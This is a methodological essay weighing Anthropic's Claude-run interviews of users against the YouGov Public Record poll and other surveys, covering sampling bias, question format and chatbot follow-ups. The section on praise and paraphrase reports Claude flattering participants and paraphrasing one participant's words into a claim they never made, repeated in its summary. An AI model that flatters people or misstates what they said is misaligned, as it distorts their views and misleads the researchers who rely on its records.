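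The regional pattern in Anthropic's interviews matches outside evidence. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, which the Social Science Research Council summarises, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

### Which way users lean

The Public Record included both users and non-users, so it gives some idea of how surveying only users would skew the results. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The figure for everyone was 64%, so Anthropic would have understated the public's worry by 10 points if it had surveyed only the daily users. The gap was the same for fear of becoming mentally dependent on AI, which 46% of daily users at work reported, compared with 62% of those who never used it there.

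About 6% of respondents used AI daily both at work and at home. They were more likely to be young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds said they were early to try new technology, compared with 30% of the public. They worried less about every harm listed. Anthropic thought this probably reflected the outlook of early adopters, in which case using AI hadn't made them less worried. But they answered almost exactly like everyone else when asked whether government should be involved in AI.

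A sample of AI users may therefore misrepresent public opinion badly on one subject and come close on another. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey shows this more clearly because it covered many areas of life. The table compares people who hadn't used AI in the past month with those who had used it many times or almost every day. It gives the percentages of each group who expect AI to have a positive or a negative effect over the next ten years.

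| Expected effect of AI on | Non-users: positive / negative | Heavy users: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 9 / 54 | 29 / 29 |
| Medical research and discoveries | 31 / 27 | 72 / 10 |
| Education and skills | 14 / 49 | 44 / 31 |
| Employment and jobs | 7 / 58 | 16 / 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 6 / 68 | 7 / 69 |

The non-user group is small, so its figures could be off by 8 or 9 points, and the medical question was asked a few months before the others. Even so, heavy users are far more hopeful about medicine and schooling and no less pessimistic about jobs or privacy. The result on jobs fits poorly with the 54% against 70% in the Public Record, but the two surveys asked different things. Annenberg asked for a forecast for the country, while Anthropic asked what people were personally worried about. Anthropic also compared daily users at work with non-users,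 who presumably include many retired people.

In the first row, heavy users in a random sample were evenly split on AI, yet about two-thirds of Anthropic's North American participants were positive. Heavy use alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Claude's users may be more enthusiastic about AI than other chatbot users, enthusiastic people may have been more likely to accept the invitation, and people may answer questions about their own lives more positively than questions about the country.

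Anthropic calls its heaviest users a preview of more intensive AI use and "possibly of where mainstream opinion is headed". There is some evidence against the second claim. Pew's figures show that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, but over roughly the same period the share who were more excited than concerned about AI slipped from 11% to 9% (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within a country, users tend to worry less than non-users, but that doesn't mean a country will worry less once more of its people use AI.

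### The objections and Anthropic's caveats

The best-known sampling objection came from Christina Wodtke, who writes for product managers and designers. *Before You Cite That Study* (Wodtke, 2025) compared Anthropic's research to asking people at a Tesla dealership about the future of electric cars. She argued that if you interview Claude users and find that they are optimistic about AI, you have found nothing.

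Wodtke was writing about the December 2025 pilot with 1,250 professionals, and she wrongly assumed that they all used Claude because the interviewer runs on Claude. Anthropic had recruited them through websites for small paid tasks, and some told the interviewer that they used ChatGPT. Her objection fits the 81,000-person study, which came out three months later, much better. She also remarked that people who sign up to take surveys for money are a peculiar population themselves, and this does apply to the pilot. Anthropic similarly warned in its list of limitations that recruiting this way might favour people with more positive or more experienced views of AI.

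Anthropic also acknowledged that participants in the larger study were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that Claude's users are probably biased towards early adopters. It said it wanted a picture of AI going well based on the hopes of people who already use it, and inviting users makes sense for that purpose. But in the same article Anthropic wrote of 67% of "people", and readers who see only that sentence won't know that these were Claude users who answered a pop-up.

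Anthropic gives fewer caveats for the Public Record. It calls the survey nationally representative and lists only one limitation, that the answers date from late 2025. It doesn't discuss how using a volunteer panel might affect the results. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that some of the results are out of date, but how much the date matters depends on the question. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points between early spring and summer 2026, while expectations of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed.

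### What a study of users can still establish

Interviews with users can show that an experience occurs, but finding out how often it occurs requires a random sample. One participant in the 81,000-person study, who is mute, built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends. Another talked to Claude instead of a friend during a difficult period and lost the friend.

Complaints are also more convincing when they come from a sample that leans towards enthusiasm. Wodtke takes the distrust of AI among scientists in the pilot seriously for this reason, arguing that heavy users should be the most confident. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle to using AI more in 79% of the interviews with scientists. Wodtke may have overestimated how much they used AI, but her reasoning is sound.

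Comparisons between groups of users can also be roughly right despite selection bias, if the bias is similar in each group. Suppose 50% of one group and 60% of another are positive about AI, and in both groups positive people are twice as likely as the rest to take part. The study will find 67% and 75%. Both figures are too high, but their order is right and the gap is 8 points instead of 10. If only the first group has this bias, the study will find 67% and 60% and get the order backwards. This could happen when comparing countries, because people who use Claude where few others do may be unusually keen on technology.

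Comparisons between groups are safest when a sample recruited in a different way supports them. In the 81,000-person study, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline because of AI, presumably in their students. In the Public Record, educators were more worried about mental dependence on AI than people in any other occupation except arts and design. The first group had accepted a pop-up invitation in Claude and the second had joined a survey panel, so the same quirk of recruitment is unlikely to explain both results.

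## What changes when people answer freely instead of choosing from a list?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic asked about hopes and fears for AI in two ways within a few weeks, and the results look very different. In interviews conducted by its chatbot, 22.3% of Claude users voiced a concern about jobs and the economy. In a YouGov poll for the Anthropic Public Record, 64% of Americans were worried about job loss. In the same poll, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while only 9.4% of the interviewees had any kind of social progress as their main wish. The form of the questions probably explains more of the gap than the difference in who was asked.

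### Remembering and recognising

According to *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003), most models of how people answer a survey question include understanding the question, retrieving or constructing an answer, and reporting it in the format the researcher wants. When people answer freely, they retrieve whatever comes to mind in a few seconds and then have to put it into words. With a list, they only have to recognise an answer. The list can remind them of answers they would otherwise have forgotten, but it can also lead them to choose answers they hadn't had in mind until they saw them.

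People also use the list to work out what kind of answer the researcher has in mind, which makes their answers easier to compare. Everyone in the Public Record saw the same 20 harms, so even those who didn't mark terrorism had a chance to consider it. If an interviewee never mentioned terrorism, we can't tell whether they fear it, since they may have run out of patience after typing about something else.

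An old worry about free answers is that they measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, tested this on American election surveys and found that almost everyone answered the open questions. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in that subject but able to answer questions on others. Anthropic's interviews fit this finding fairly well, since only 1% of participants failed to describe a vision for AI, though Anthropic had already excluded the most minimal interviews.

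Free answers should also show what matters most to people, if important things come to mind first. Geer (1991) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, and found that, on balance, free answers do show this. He also pointed out that researchers had switched to multiple-choice questions because free answers cost more to code, not because they measured opinion badly. Language models have removed most of that cost, which is one reason companies can now interview tens of thousands of people.

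### The classic experiments

Researchers test the effect of a question's format by splitting a sample at random and giving each half a different version. The halves differ only by chance, so any large difference in the answers must come from the format. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser of the University of Michigan revived this kind of research in the 1970s, and their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* is still the standard work. In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott ran a deliberately extreme test. They gave half their respondents a list of four problems that hardly anyone names unprompted (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and told them they could name a different problem. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them, giving some a list of five issues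 and others no list.

| Question | Answer | Free | From a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important thing for a child to learn for life (Schuman and Presser) | To think for themselves | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Most important problem facing the country (Schuman and Scott) | Quality of public schools | 1.2% | 32% |
| Most important problem facing the country (Schuman and Scott) | Any of the four listed problems | 2.4% | 60% |
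| Issue that mattered most to your vote (Pew) | The economy | 35% | 58% |
| Issue that mattered most to your vote (Pew) | Anything not on the list | 43% | 8% |

In the Schuman and Scott experiment, three in five people given the list chose a problem that almost nobody who answered freely had named, even though they could have named something else. A pollster who saw only the list version would have reported that Americans regarded schools as a leading national problem. Pew's list distorted the results less because it included the economy, which was the most common free answer and came first either way. But the list still hid the many other reasons people had for their vote.

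Open questions can mislead too. Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important national or world events and changes of the previous 50 years. Fewer than 2% of those answering freely named the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it from a list. Those answering freely probably took the question to be about wars and assassinations, rather than thinking computers trivial, while those given the list could see that inventions counted. Schuman and Presser found a similar gap when asking about the country's most important problem. About 16% named crime freely, and about 35% chose it from a list. Perhaps people who thought of crime as a local matter didn't realise it was an acceptable answer.

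Question format can change which groups appear to differ. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that the choice between open and closed questions may affect how strongly answers correlate with education. Several other choices, such as whether to offer a middle option, mostly changed the overall percentages. In the Public Record, worry about job loss rose with education. Free answers may well show the same pattern, but Anthropic can't assume they would.

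### What a chatbot's follow-ups add

The early experiments compared a list with a single open question. An AI interviewer also asks follow-up questions, and Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these questions in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*. In July 2024, their team at NORC randomly divided 1,800 members of an online panel into three groups. All answered questions about the country's most important problem, the economy, their main news source and, if they had a job, their occupation. One group got an ordinary questionnaire. In the second, a chatbot asked people to elaborate on their free answers, and in the third, it checked whether it had understood them.

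Coders who didn't know which group the answers came from found that people asked to elaborate on their opinions gave more specific answers and more reasons. But their vocabulary was no more distinctive than before, and in some cases less so. The follow-ups seem to have made people say more about subjects they had already raised, and rarely to have prompted new ones. This matters for the figure on jobs because if Claude asks someone three good questions about made-up citations, the person will say a lot about them but may never mention unemployment.

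Chats in which the chatbot asked people to elaborate took six minutes on average, compared with three for the ordinary questionnaire. Respondents found these chats slightly less easy and less satisfying. The effect on dropout is less clear. The paper reports that 43 people left the ordinary version and 88 left the version in which the chatbot checked its understanding, for the same number of completed interviews. But in its statistical analysis, it was the requests to elaborate that raised dropout, by two or three percentage points at the first question and not at later ones. The chatbot ran on a descendant of GPT-3, so a current model might ask better questions.

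Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, used a newer model, GPT-4o, for longer typed interviews about migration with people in Germany. They also tried GPT-5, but with their instructions it asked too many follow-up questions. Other participants spoke to a voice system, and everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire on the same subject. People who typed wrote about 300 words on average over eleven and a half minutes, while those who spoke produced twice as many words in less time. Typed replies also got shorter after about the tenth exchange. Anthropic's interviews are typed and ask about concerns towards the end, so their answers about concerns may be shorter for the same reason.

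Most participants said the interview had captured their views better than the questionnaire, but many of them, particularly those who had typed their answers, said they would prefer a questionnaire next time. Of the 1,039 people who started, only 571 completed interviews that the researchers could use, and these opinions are theirs. A technical fault in matching records excluded about a quarter of the original group. Others gave up, most often when they had been told to use the voice system.

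The main benefit of the interviews was in what people said. On an 11-point scale from easier to tighter immigration, supporters of Germany's Social Democrats averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal Free Democrats 6.6. In the interviews, social cohesion made up 19% of the Social Democrats' points about migration but only 9% of the Free Democrats'. Wuttke and colleagues argue that people with similar scores can have different reasons for them. These two averages aren't very close, though, so some of the difference in emphasis may reflect different positions. In the example Wuttke and colleagues give, one opponent of immigration might be thinking of her search for a flat while another repeats a view she grew up with and has never really examined, and a questionnaire would record the same number for both.

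An earlier and much smaller test, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), found that coders rated answers given to AI and human interviewers as similar in quality, though the small sample left a lot of room for error. Using a chatbot saves staff time but shifts some of the burden to respondents, since three extra minutes from each of a thousand people adds up to 50 hours.

Wuttke and colleagues still recommend standard surveys for recording simple facts, estimating how many people hold a view and tracking well-known attitudes over time. They recommend interviews for finding out how people reason about an issue and what they bring up unprompted. By that advice, Anthropic's interviews are more useful for their quotations and explanations than for their percentages.

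### How 22% and 64% can both be right

If only people who worry about jobs bring the subject up, then:

share who mention jobs = share who worry about jobs × share of the worried who bring it up

If 64% of people are worried, 35% of the worried people would have to raise the subject unprompted to produce Anthropic's 22.3%. So both figures can be true of the same population.

This seems plausible given what people were asked. In Anthropic's wording, Claude asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". The question doesn't mention worry, and it refers back to the wish the person has just described, so someone who wants AI to sort her email might think of companies reading it. Interviewees raised two or three concerns on average, whereas YouGov's respondents went through a list of 20 harms and only had to recognise the ones that bothered them.

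The calculation doesn't prove that a third is the right number, because the interviews can't show how many people were worried and said nothing. North Americans make the better comparison with the poll, and 24.6% of them mentioned jobs. That figure fits several different truths:

| If this share of interviewees worried about jobs | This share of them must have mentioned it |
|---|---|
| 64%, as in the American public | 38% |
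| 54%, as in Americans who use AI daily at work | 46% |
| 40% | 62% |
| 25% | 98% |

Free answers give a rough minimum for how many people share a concern. If Claude coded the answers correctly, at least about a quarter of the North American interviewees had some concern about jobs or the economy, and the real share was probably much higher.

The gap is much the same for the other fears. In the poll, 56% worried that people would depend on AI for their thinking and 52% worried about misinformation, while the nearest categories in the interviews came to 16.3% and 13.6%. The share worried about jobs therefore fell somewhat less when people answered freely instead of choosing from a list. This fits Anthropic's finding that concern about jobs was the best predictor of an interviewee's overall attitude, which suggests that jobs were on people's minds.

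The two studies disagree more about what else people fear. Unreliability was the most common worry in the interviews but wasn't among the top five in the poll. In the interviews, 11.7% of people also complained that AI is too restricted, and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. The sample must explain some of this difference, because these problems mostly affect regular users. But a pollster listing harms for the general public might also never think to include "AI refuses too much". The best argument for letting people answer freely is that they can raise complaints researchers don't anticipate.

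### Why so few interviewees wished for cures

The gap on curing disease has other causes. The most important may be that the magic-wand question asked what AI would do "for you". A healthy person who wants AI to cure Alzheimer's might still wish for help with their accounts. Claude's follow-up questions then led many people from talking about work to talking about family. Interviewees who did wish for social progress often talked about medicine, and Anthropic says many of them had been ill or had lost a relative.

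YouGov's question about hopes for AI didn't include the words "for you", and its list of answers included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Once people see that option, it is hard to prefer another. Being on the list probably also drew people to helping people with disabilities, which came second at 36%.

The counting also differs, because each poll respondent could choose three hopes, while Claude recorded one main wish per interviewee. If the people who chose curing disease were equally likely to rank it first, second or third, it was the top hope of 16% of Americans, which is much closer to 9.4%. The true figure could be higher, since the even split is an assumption. Anthropic could remove this difference without another survey by publishing how many people ranked each hope first.

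The interviews and the poll also differ much less on therapy and companionship than their rankings suggest. "Personal transformation", which includes both, was the second most common wish in the interviews at 13.7%, while therapy and reducing loneliness came near the bottom of the poll. But only about a fifth of the interviewees in that category, roughly 3% of all participants, wanted help with their mental health. People might also be less willing to choose "therapy" as a hope for society than to tell a chatbot that it helped them through a divorce.

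### An experiment that would settle it

Anthropic's results on jobs fill two cells of a table that has four:

| | Free answers in a chat | Ratings of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude users | 22.3% (24.6% in North America) | No data |
| American public | No data | 64% |

The two results come from different groups of people and different question formats. If Claude users had chosen from a list, they would also have reached 64% if the format explained the whole gap, or stayed at about 25% if the sample did. The published results are compatible with either explanation.

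The Public Record offers a clue about the missing figure for Claude users. The poll's figure is 10 points lower among Americans who use AI daily at work than among the public, which leaves about 29 of the 39 points between 64% and 24.6% to explain. The people who accepted Claude's invitation may have been more relaxed about AI than the average daily user, but they would have to be less than half as likely to worry to account for the whole gap. So the format, including how the questions were worded and the answers counted, is probably the larger cause.

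A split-sample experiment could show how much the format and the sample each affect the answers. Anthropic would randomly give half of a group of Americans from YouGov's panel an interview with Claude and the other half a list, and do the same with American Claude users in the same week. Everyone would get the same basic question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", and mentioning a worry in the interview would count the same as marking it on the list. Comparing the formats within each group would show the effect of the format, and comparing the groups within each format would show the effect of the sample. The format might also affect one group more than the other.

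This experiment needn't be expensive. It would need 2,000 people, 500 in each of the four cells, whereas Anthropic's two studies used over 132,000. With cells of that size, chance would rarely move a difference between two cells by more than about six percentage points, and the gap to explain is more than six times that. A further 500 people from each source could answer in an empty text box without follow-ups, which would separate the effect of answering freely from the effect of talking to Claude. It would be a mistake to save money by giving everyone both versions in the same order. Wuttke and colleagues did this, and they acknowledge that the interview had primed people before they reached the questionnaire.

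The experiment would measure the effect of each format but would not show which one records people's "real" opinion. Schuman and Presser found no strong evidence that open questions were superior, but Rosenfeld Media quotes them as saying that eliminating such questions entirely "would be a serious mistake". Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws on their work to recommend starting with open questions and testing a lot. The free answers then become the options for the list.

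Anthropic couldn't have fully followed that advice the first time, because YouGov began polling in November 2025 and the large interview study took place in December. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly, and it can now use its 80,508 interviews to check whether its lists of 17 hopes and 20 harms left out anything people care about.

### How the wording of a list affects the result

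Even with a fixed list, the percentages can depend on how the options are worded and ordered. Americans are much more supportive of "aid to the poor" than of "welfare", an example Matthew Salganik uses in his textbook *Bit by Bit*. Order can matter because, as Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed, people reading a long list may settle for an early option that seems good enough. YouGov could have dealt with this by shuffling the 17 hopes for each person, but Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the methods whether YouGov did.

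The biggest problem in the Public Record is that the questions about hopes and fears had different rules. Respondents could choose only three hopes, but they could mark as many harms as they liked and then rated how worried they were. Anthropic warned that the two sets of numbers aren't comparable, but the warning is easy to miss in an article that gives 48% for the leading hope and 64% for the leading fear in consecutive bullet points.

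The question format has a large effect on the overall impression. If everyone picks three of 17 hopes, the average hope can't get more than 17.6%, however hopeful people are. The fears had no such limit, and at least a quarter of Americans had some worry about each of the 20 harms. These two questions would make almost any population seem to fear AI more than it hopes for anything from it. Americans may in fact feel that way, and other polls point in that direction.

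The rating scale for fears had five points, and Anthropic counted the top four, from "somewhat worried" up, as worried. Suppose 36% of people choose the lowest point and 24%, 18%, 12% and 10% choose the next four in order. Anthropic's rule would count 64% as worried. Counting from the middle of the scale would give 40%, and counting only the top two points would give 22%. The published article doesn't give the real distribution, so readers can't tell whether most of the 64% are deeply or only slightly worried. Anthropic's threshold is defensible, since "somewhat worried" is a kind of worry, but the full distribution would be more informative than any cut-off.

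### Asking scientists about the future and the present

OpenAI's survey of scientists shows how much a result can depend on the cut-off when nearly everyone leans the same way. Liao and colleagues asked about an imagined discovery ten years away and, from the answers, reported that 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes, 244 of the 250 who answered expected AI to bring the discovery sooner by some amount. Only 72% expected to gain at least three years, and 21.6% seven or more.

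Those answers could have supported a headline of 98%, 72% or 22%. The 98% excluded only scientists who believed that AI wouldn't bring an important discovery forward at all in ten years, and probably few people who had applied for free access to OpenAI's models believed that. The scientists may well be right about the future, but the question was about the date of one discovery, while the reported finding is about the rate of discovery in a whole field. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant whom 许 quoted, feared that scientists who get their ideas from AI would crowd into the same popular topics. A scientist who agreed with her could still have expected one important discovery to come early, but the question gave no way to express both views.

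Codreanu and colleagues at Google asked scientists more about their present work, and some of their questions could produce bad news as easily as good. About 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The survey also found that scientists spent substantial time verifying AI's output and were moving towards safer research questions. These findings, like the headline saving of nearly seven hours a week, are based on scientists' own impressions. But it is easier for scientists to assess their current backlog than to imagine an unnamed discovery in 2036.

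Google's results also suggest a reason to doubt the size of the gains OpenAI's respondents predicted. On average, those respondents said their current work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. If every step towards a ten-year discovery sped up by that much, the discovery would arrive almost five years early. About half of the respondents predicted a gain of three to six years, so they may have applied their own speedup to the whole process. But Codreanu and colleagues found that when AI speeds up analysis and writing, work piles up at the physical experiments, which would still take as long as before.

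## Does the AI interviewer influence the answers it records?

Claude chooses its own follow-up questions, and it paraphrases and often praises what people tell it, all of which can affect their answers. Several participants in the 81,000-person study have published transcripts, in which Claude asks the same main questions but responds to the replies in ways that a questionnaire could not.

### From faster email to time with family

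In *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, the participant @austegard.com reproduced the whole conversation. After the warm-up about their last use of a chatbot, they answered the magic-wand question by wishing for a "co-brain" that would remember and connect all their ideas, and for help with chores such as laundry. Of these two wishes, Claude followed up only on the co-brain, asking what it would make possible "beyond just having better memory or organization" and what "larger hope" lay behind it. Another participant's transcript, *what the ai*, begins with the same warm-up and magic-wand question.

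Claude then asked @austegard.com for an example of AI taking a step towards this vision, and whether AI might develop in ways contrary to it. They answered the second question with technical ideas about how chatbots could store memories. Claude rephrased the question, and they complained about censorship, flattery and commercialism in various chatbots. On a paper form, the first reply would probably have counted as no concern, so asking again improved the answer here.

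The order of the questions may also have kept some worries out of Anthropic's ranking of concerns. Anthropic says it drew the ranking from answers to a question about what would run contrary to the vision a person had already described. But @austegard.com mentioned the people whom AI would put out of work only at the very end, when Claude asked if there was anything else. In the other complete transcript, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the participant described a harmful conversation with a chatbot at the same point. If Anthropic used only answers to the earlier question, the ranking leaves out both remarks, and this would be another reason why so few interviewees seemed worried about jobs.

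In Anthropic's published wording, the middle question is whether AI had "ever taken a step towards that vision", and 81% said it had. But in both complete transcripts, Claude asked participants to describe a time when AI had felt like such a step, which assumes there was one. @austegard.com resisted ("not in the way I'm asking for"), but a less confident person might search for a success to report. Two transcripts are too few to show how often Claude used this wording, but if it usually did, the 81% is probably somewhat too high.

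The request for a larger hope matters most, because it changed what people seemed to want. Anthropic wrote that automating email became, "in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family". Hardly anyone wants less email for its own sake, so asking why they want it can bring out a real reason they hadn't thought to type. But almost any practical wish leads to family, health or happiness after enough such questions, and family is an answer that makes a person look good. Asking for a larger hope also suggests that the first one was too small. Someone who mainly wants a less annoying inbox may then give a nobler answer that is also true but has little to do with why they use AI.

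The choice of when to stop asking questions can also affect how an answer is categorized. With no follow-up, a wish for faster email would probably count as "professional excellence". After one more question, it might count as "time freedom", and after another, as a wish to be a calmer parent. But the follow-up doesn't dictate the answer. When Claude asked participant #80,508 what AI's help would "free you up to actually do", they said nothing about family and compared themselves to the conductor of a symphony.

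Anthropic concluded that most of the visions "collapse into an underlying desire" to live better, not simply work faster. That conclusion rests heavily on what people said after the follow-up. The company could have Claude classify everyone's first reply to the magic-wand question separately and publish both sets of percentages. That would show how many people changed category, but not whether the interviewer had uncovered their motive or supplied it.

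### Do hopes and fears really go together?

One of Anthropic's main findings is that the same people tend to mention a benefit of AI and the matching harm, such as learning more and thinking less. The interview might have produced this pattern by itself, since Claude asked people for a wish and then for something that would run against it. Anthropic acknowledged that this order may have led people to dwell on such tensions and on the positive side of AI. It replied with an argument about how often hopes and fears occur together:

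co-occurrence ratio = share who mention both / (share who mention the benefit × share who mention the harm)

Emotional support was mentioned as a benefit of AI by 16% of participants, and 12% mentioned the harm of becoming dependent on AI for it. If the two were unrelated, 1.9% would have mentioned both (0.16 × 0.12). Anthropic reports that 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% mentioned both, three times the expected share. Across the five pairs of benefits and harms it studied, the share who mentioned both was 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected share. Anthropic argued that if the structure of the interview caused this overlap, the ratio would be roughly the same for every pair and every group of people.

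This argument rules out less than it seems to. If the interview had raised every ratio by half, the true values would run from about 1.1 to 2.0. The weakest pair would then hardly be linked at all, and the published figures would still vary as much as they do.

Talkative people could also raise all the ratios. If half the participants were three times as likely as the rest to mention any given topic, because they write more, two unrelated topics would have a ratio of 1.25.

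There is also little reason to expect an artefact to be uniform. Dependence is an obvious risk of emotional support, so someone asked what could go wrong is likely to mention it, while someone who hopes to start a business with AI may not think of other people's lost jobs. The ratios also have different upper limits. Half of the participants mentioned saving time, and 18% mentioned the matching harm, that the time saved is an illusion. Even if all of that 18% had also mentioned saving time, the ratio could not have exceeded 2. For emotional support, the limit is above 6.

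Other evidence supports Anthropic better. *What do you want from AI?* cites figures from the study's appendix showing that the average correlation between benefit and harm was 0.20 for things that had already happened and 0.07 for things people only expected. If the link arose only because the questions prompted people to imagine a downside, one would expect it to be at least as strong for imagined harms. Anthropic also points out that people who wanted emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about being denied it, even though Claude had asked what would go against their vision.

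So some of the link is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic could measure the effect of question order by asking half the participants in its next study about concerns first. It could also calculate the ratio for mismatched pairs, such as emotional support and made-up citations, and use that instead of 1 as the baseline.

### The old dispute over flexible interviewers

Survey researchers were debating interviewer influence long before chatbots. In standardised interviewing, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written and explains nothing, so that differences between answers come from the respondents, not the interviewers. The opposing view is that the same words can mean different things to different people. A teacher asked how many hours she worked last week may not know whether to count marking essays on Sunday. A conversational interviewer can tell her that marking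 counts, but a standardised one can only repeat the question.

Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad made the best-known case for conversational interviewing in 1997. Wuttke and colleagues cite their work among studies showing that a flexible interviewer who engages with respondents' questions can improve the data. This kind of flexibility helps people understand what the researcher is asking. Claude did something similar when it rephrased the question about concerns for @austegard.com. But asking for a larger hope replaces a question about what someone wants from AI with one about why they want it, so the evidence for helping people understand a question doesn't apply.

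### AI and human interviewers compared

Human interviewers also influence answers, so a fair test compares AI interviewers with human ones. In a small 2024 study by Wuttke and colleagues, GPT-4 interviewed five students about politics and fellow students interviewed six others. Two research assistants checked every turn against the interviewing rules. The AI and the humans broke the rules about equally often, but in different ways. The AI accounted for 67% of the cases in which an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it ("Your definition of politics is quite insightful"). The humans accounted for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested what to say.

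Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by an AI or a human about getting help with their studies. Everyone typed in the same chat window. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, and the human interviewers had some training but weren't experts. On the first day the AI repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system.

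In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) had eight sociology doctoral students grade interview transcripts without telling them who or what had conducted each interview. The students compared each interview with what a top expert could have achieved in a 30-minute text chat.

| Study | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuttke and colleagues (2024) | Broken rules per interview | 72 | 64 |
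| Wuttke and colleagues (2024) | Average length of an answer, in words | 52 | 33 |
| Guven and colleagues | Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Guven and colleagues | Average length of an answer, in characters | 112 | 150 |
| Guven and colleagues | How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Geiecke and Jaravel | Grade for typed interviews, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The samples are small, and chance could explain several of these differences, including the last two. Guven and colleagues calculated that human interviewers might still have an advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity. The evidence that the AI asked more questions is stronger, and it did so because it wrote each one in about three seconds, while the humans took 39. Typing also puts human interviewers at a disadvantage. In Geiecke and Jaravel's test, human experts who met respondents face to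 face scored 3.6, and an AI that spoke aloud scored 3.9. When the graders judged the same transcripts against what an expert could do in person, the face-to-face interviews scored higher, 3.6 to 3.4.

In a chat window, an AI can evidently interview about as well as moderately trained people. It also gets fuller answers than an empty text box. When Geiecke and Jaravel asked Americans what gave their lives meaning, AI interviews drew 142% more words. But these comparisons had no known correct answers to check the replies against, and even a long, specific reply can be one that the interviewer encouraged.

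### Praise and paraphrase

Claude repeatedly praises the participants in both complete transcripts from the 81,000-person study. It called one participant's reply "a powerful vision" and told the other that a thought was "beautifully articulated". Participants could infer little from praise for every reply, but if Claude mostly praises ambitious or heartfelt ones, they may learn during the conversation to give that kind.

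Paraphrases can do more damage. Participant #80,508 told Claude they had been "lost in a pretty bad mental space" for a few days after chatting to an AI about stress. Claude paraphrased this as "losing your sense of self", which they hadn't said, and repeated the idea in its closing summary. The participant didn't correct it. This exaggeration made AI look worse, so such distortions don't always favour the company. But a classifier that reads the whole transcript could attribute Claude's version to the participant.

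The pilot's transcripts are public, so outsiders could find out how common this is in them. *InterviewPlayground* includes an automated judge that counts an interviewer's leading questions, unclear questions and supportive remarks. Such a count wouldn't show how much the remarks changed the answers. Measuring that would require an experiment with a plainer interviewer.

### Candour and language

People tend to give more socially acceptable answers when another person asks the questions, so an AI interviewer may get some more honest ones. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and those who preferred talking to an AI often said they found it non-judgmental. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% of 66 respondents said they had felt less pressure than they would with a human researcher, but more respondents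 leaned towards a human interviewer (38%) than towards an AI (20%). Neither study checked whether people had revealed more to the AI.

According to *What do you want from AI?*, Anthropic's researchers hadn't expected people to be so candid about grief, money and failed relationships, and put it down partly to the low social risk of confiding in a machine. A reader who had run large surveys inside other products disagreed in the comments, saying that simple open questions, with no AI conversation, had also drawn intensely personal answers.

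Less social pressure can also make it easier to refuse to answer. Guven and colleagues gave everyone a button for skipping questions. Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI used it, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 who talked to a human did. The students may instead have tired of the AI's many follow-ups, and the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Much less is known about the effect of language, although Claude conducted its interviews in 70 languages. Geiecke and Jaravel's system earned high ratings in both English and French, but on different topics, so the ratings don't show that it behaved the same way in both. If Claude probes harder or praises more in Korean than in English, the interviewer caused some of the regional differences in Anthropic's results. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, 18% of participants voiced no concern about AI, compared with 8%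 in North America. Some of that gap could come from how persistently Claude asked. Randomly assigning bilingual people to one language or the other would help to separate Claude's influence from real differences in opinion.

### Being questioned by the product

Anthropic's interviews had people talk to an AI about AI, which Anthropic listed among the limitations of its pilot. The experiments with human interviewers covered politics, participants' studies or other ordinary subjects. Some participants in Anthropic's larger study regarded the interviewer as the product itself. For example, the South Korean user who had lost a friend after confiding in Claude told the interviewer they had "talked more with you".

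Being interviewed by Claude might make people polite, but @austegard.com still told Claude that its memory feature was "more of a hindrance than a help". The interviewer may have a greater effect on what people choose to talk about. Claude began by promising that the answers would help shape how Anthropic thinks about AI, which invites people to respond as customers. Customers ask for fewer errors and refusals, and both complaints ranked higher in the interviews than one would expect from a poll of the public. Anthropic could measure the effect by giving half of the participants the same interviewer under another name, on a website with no connection to Claude.

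### What users report and what the logs show

In the pilot, the figure for using AI as a helper was 65% in people's own reports and 47% in usage logs. One possible explanation for the gap is that people described their use to the interviewer in a flattering way.

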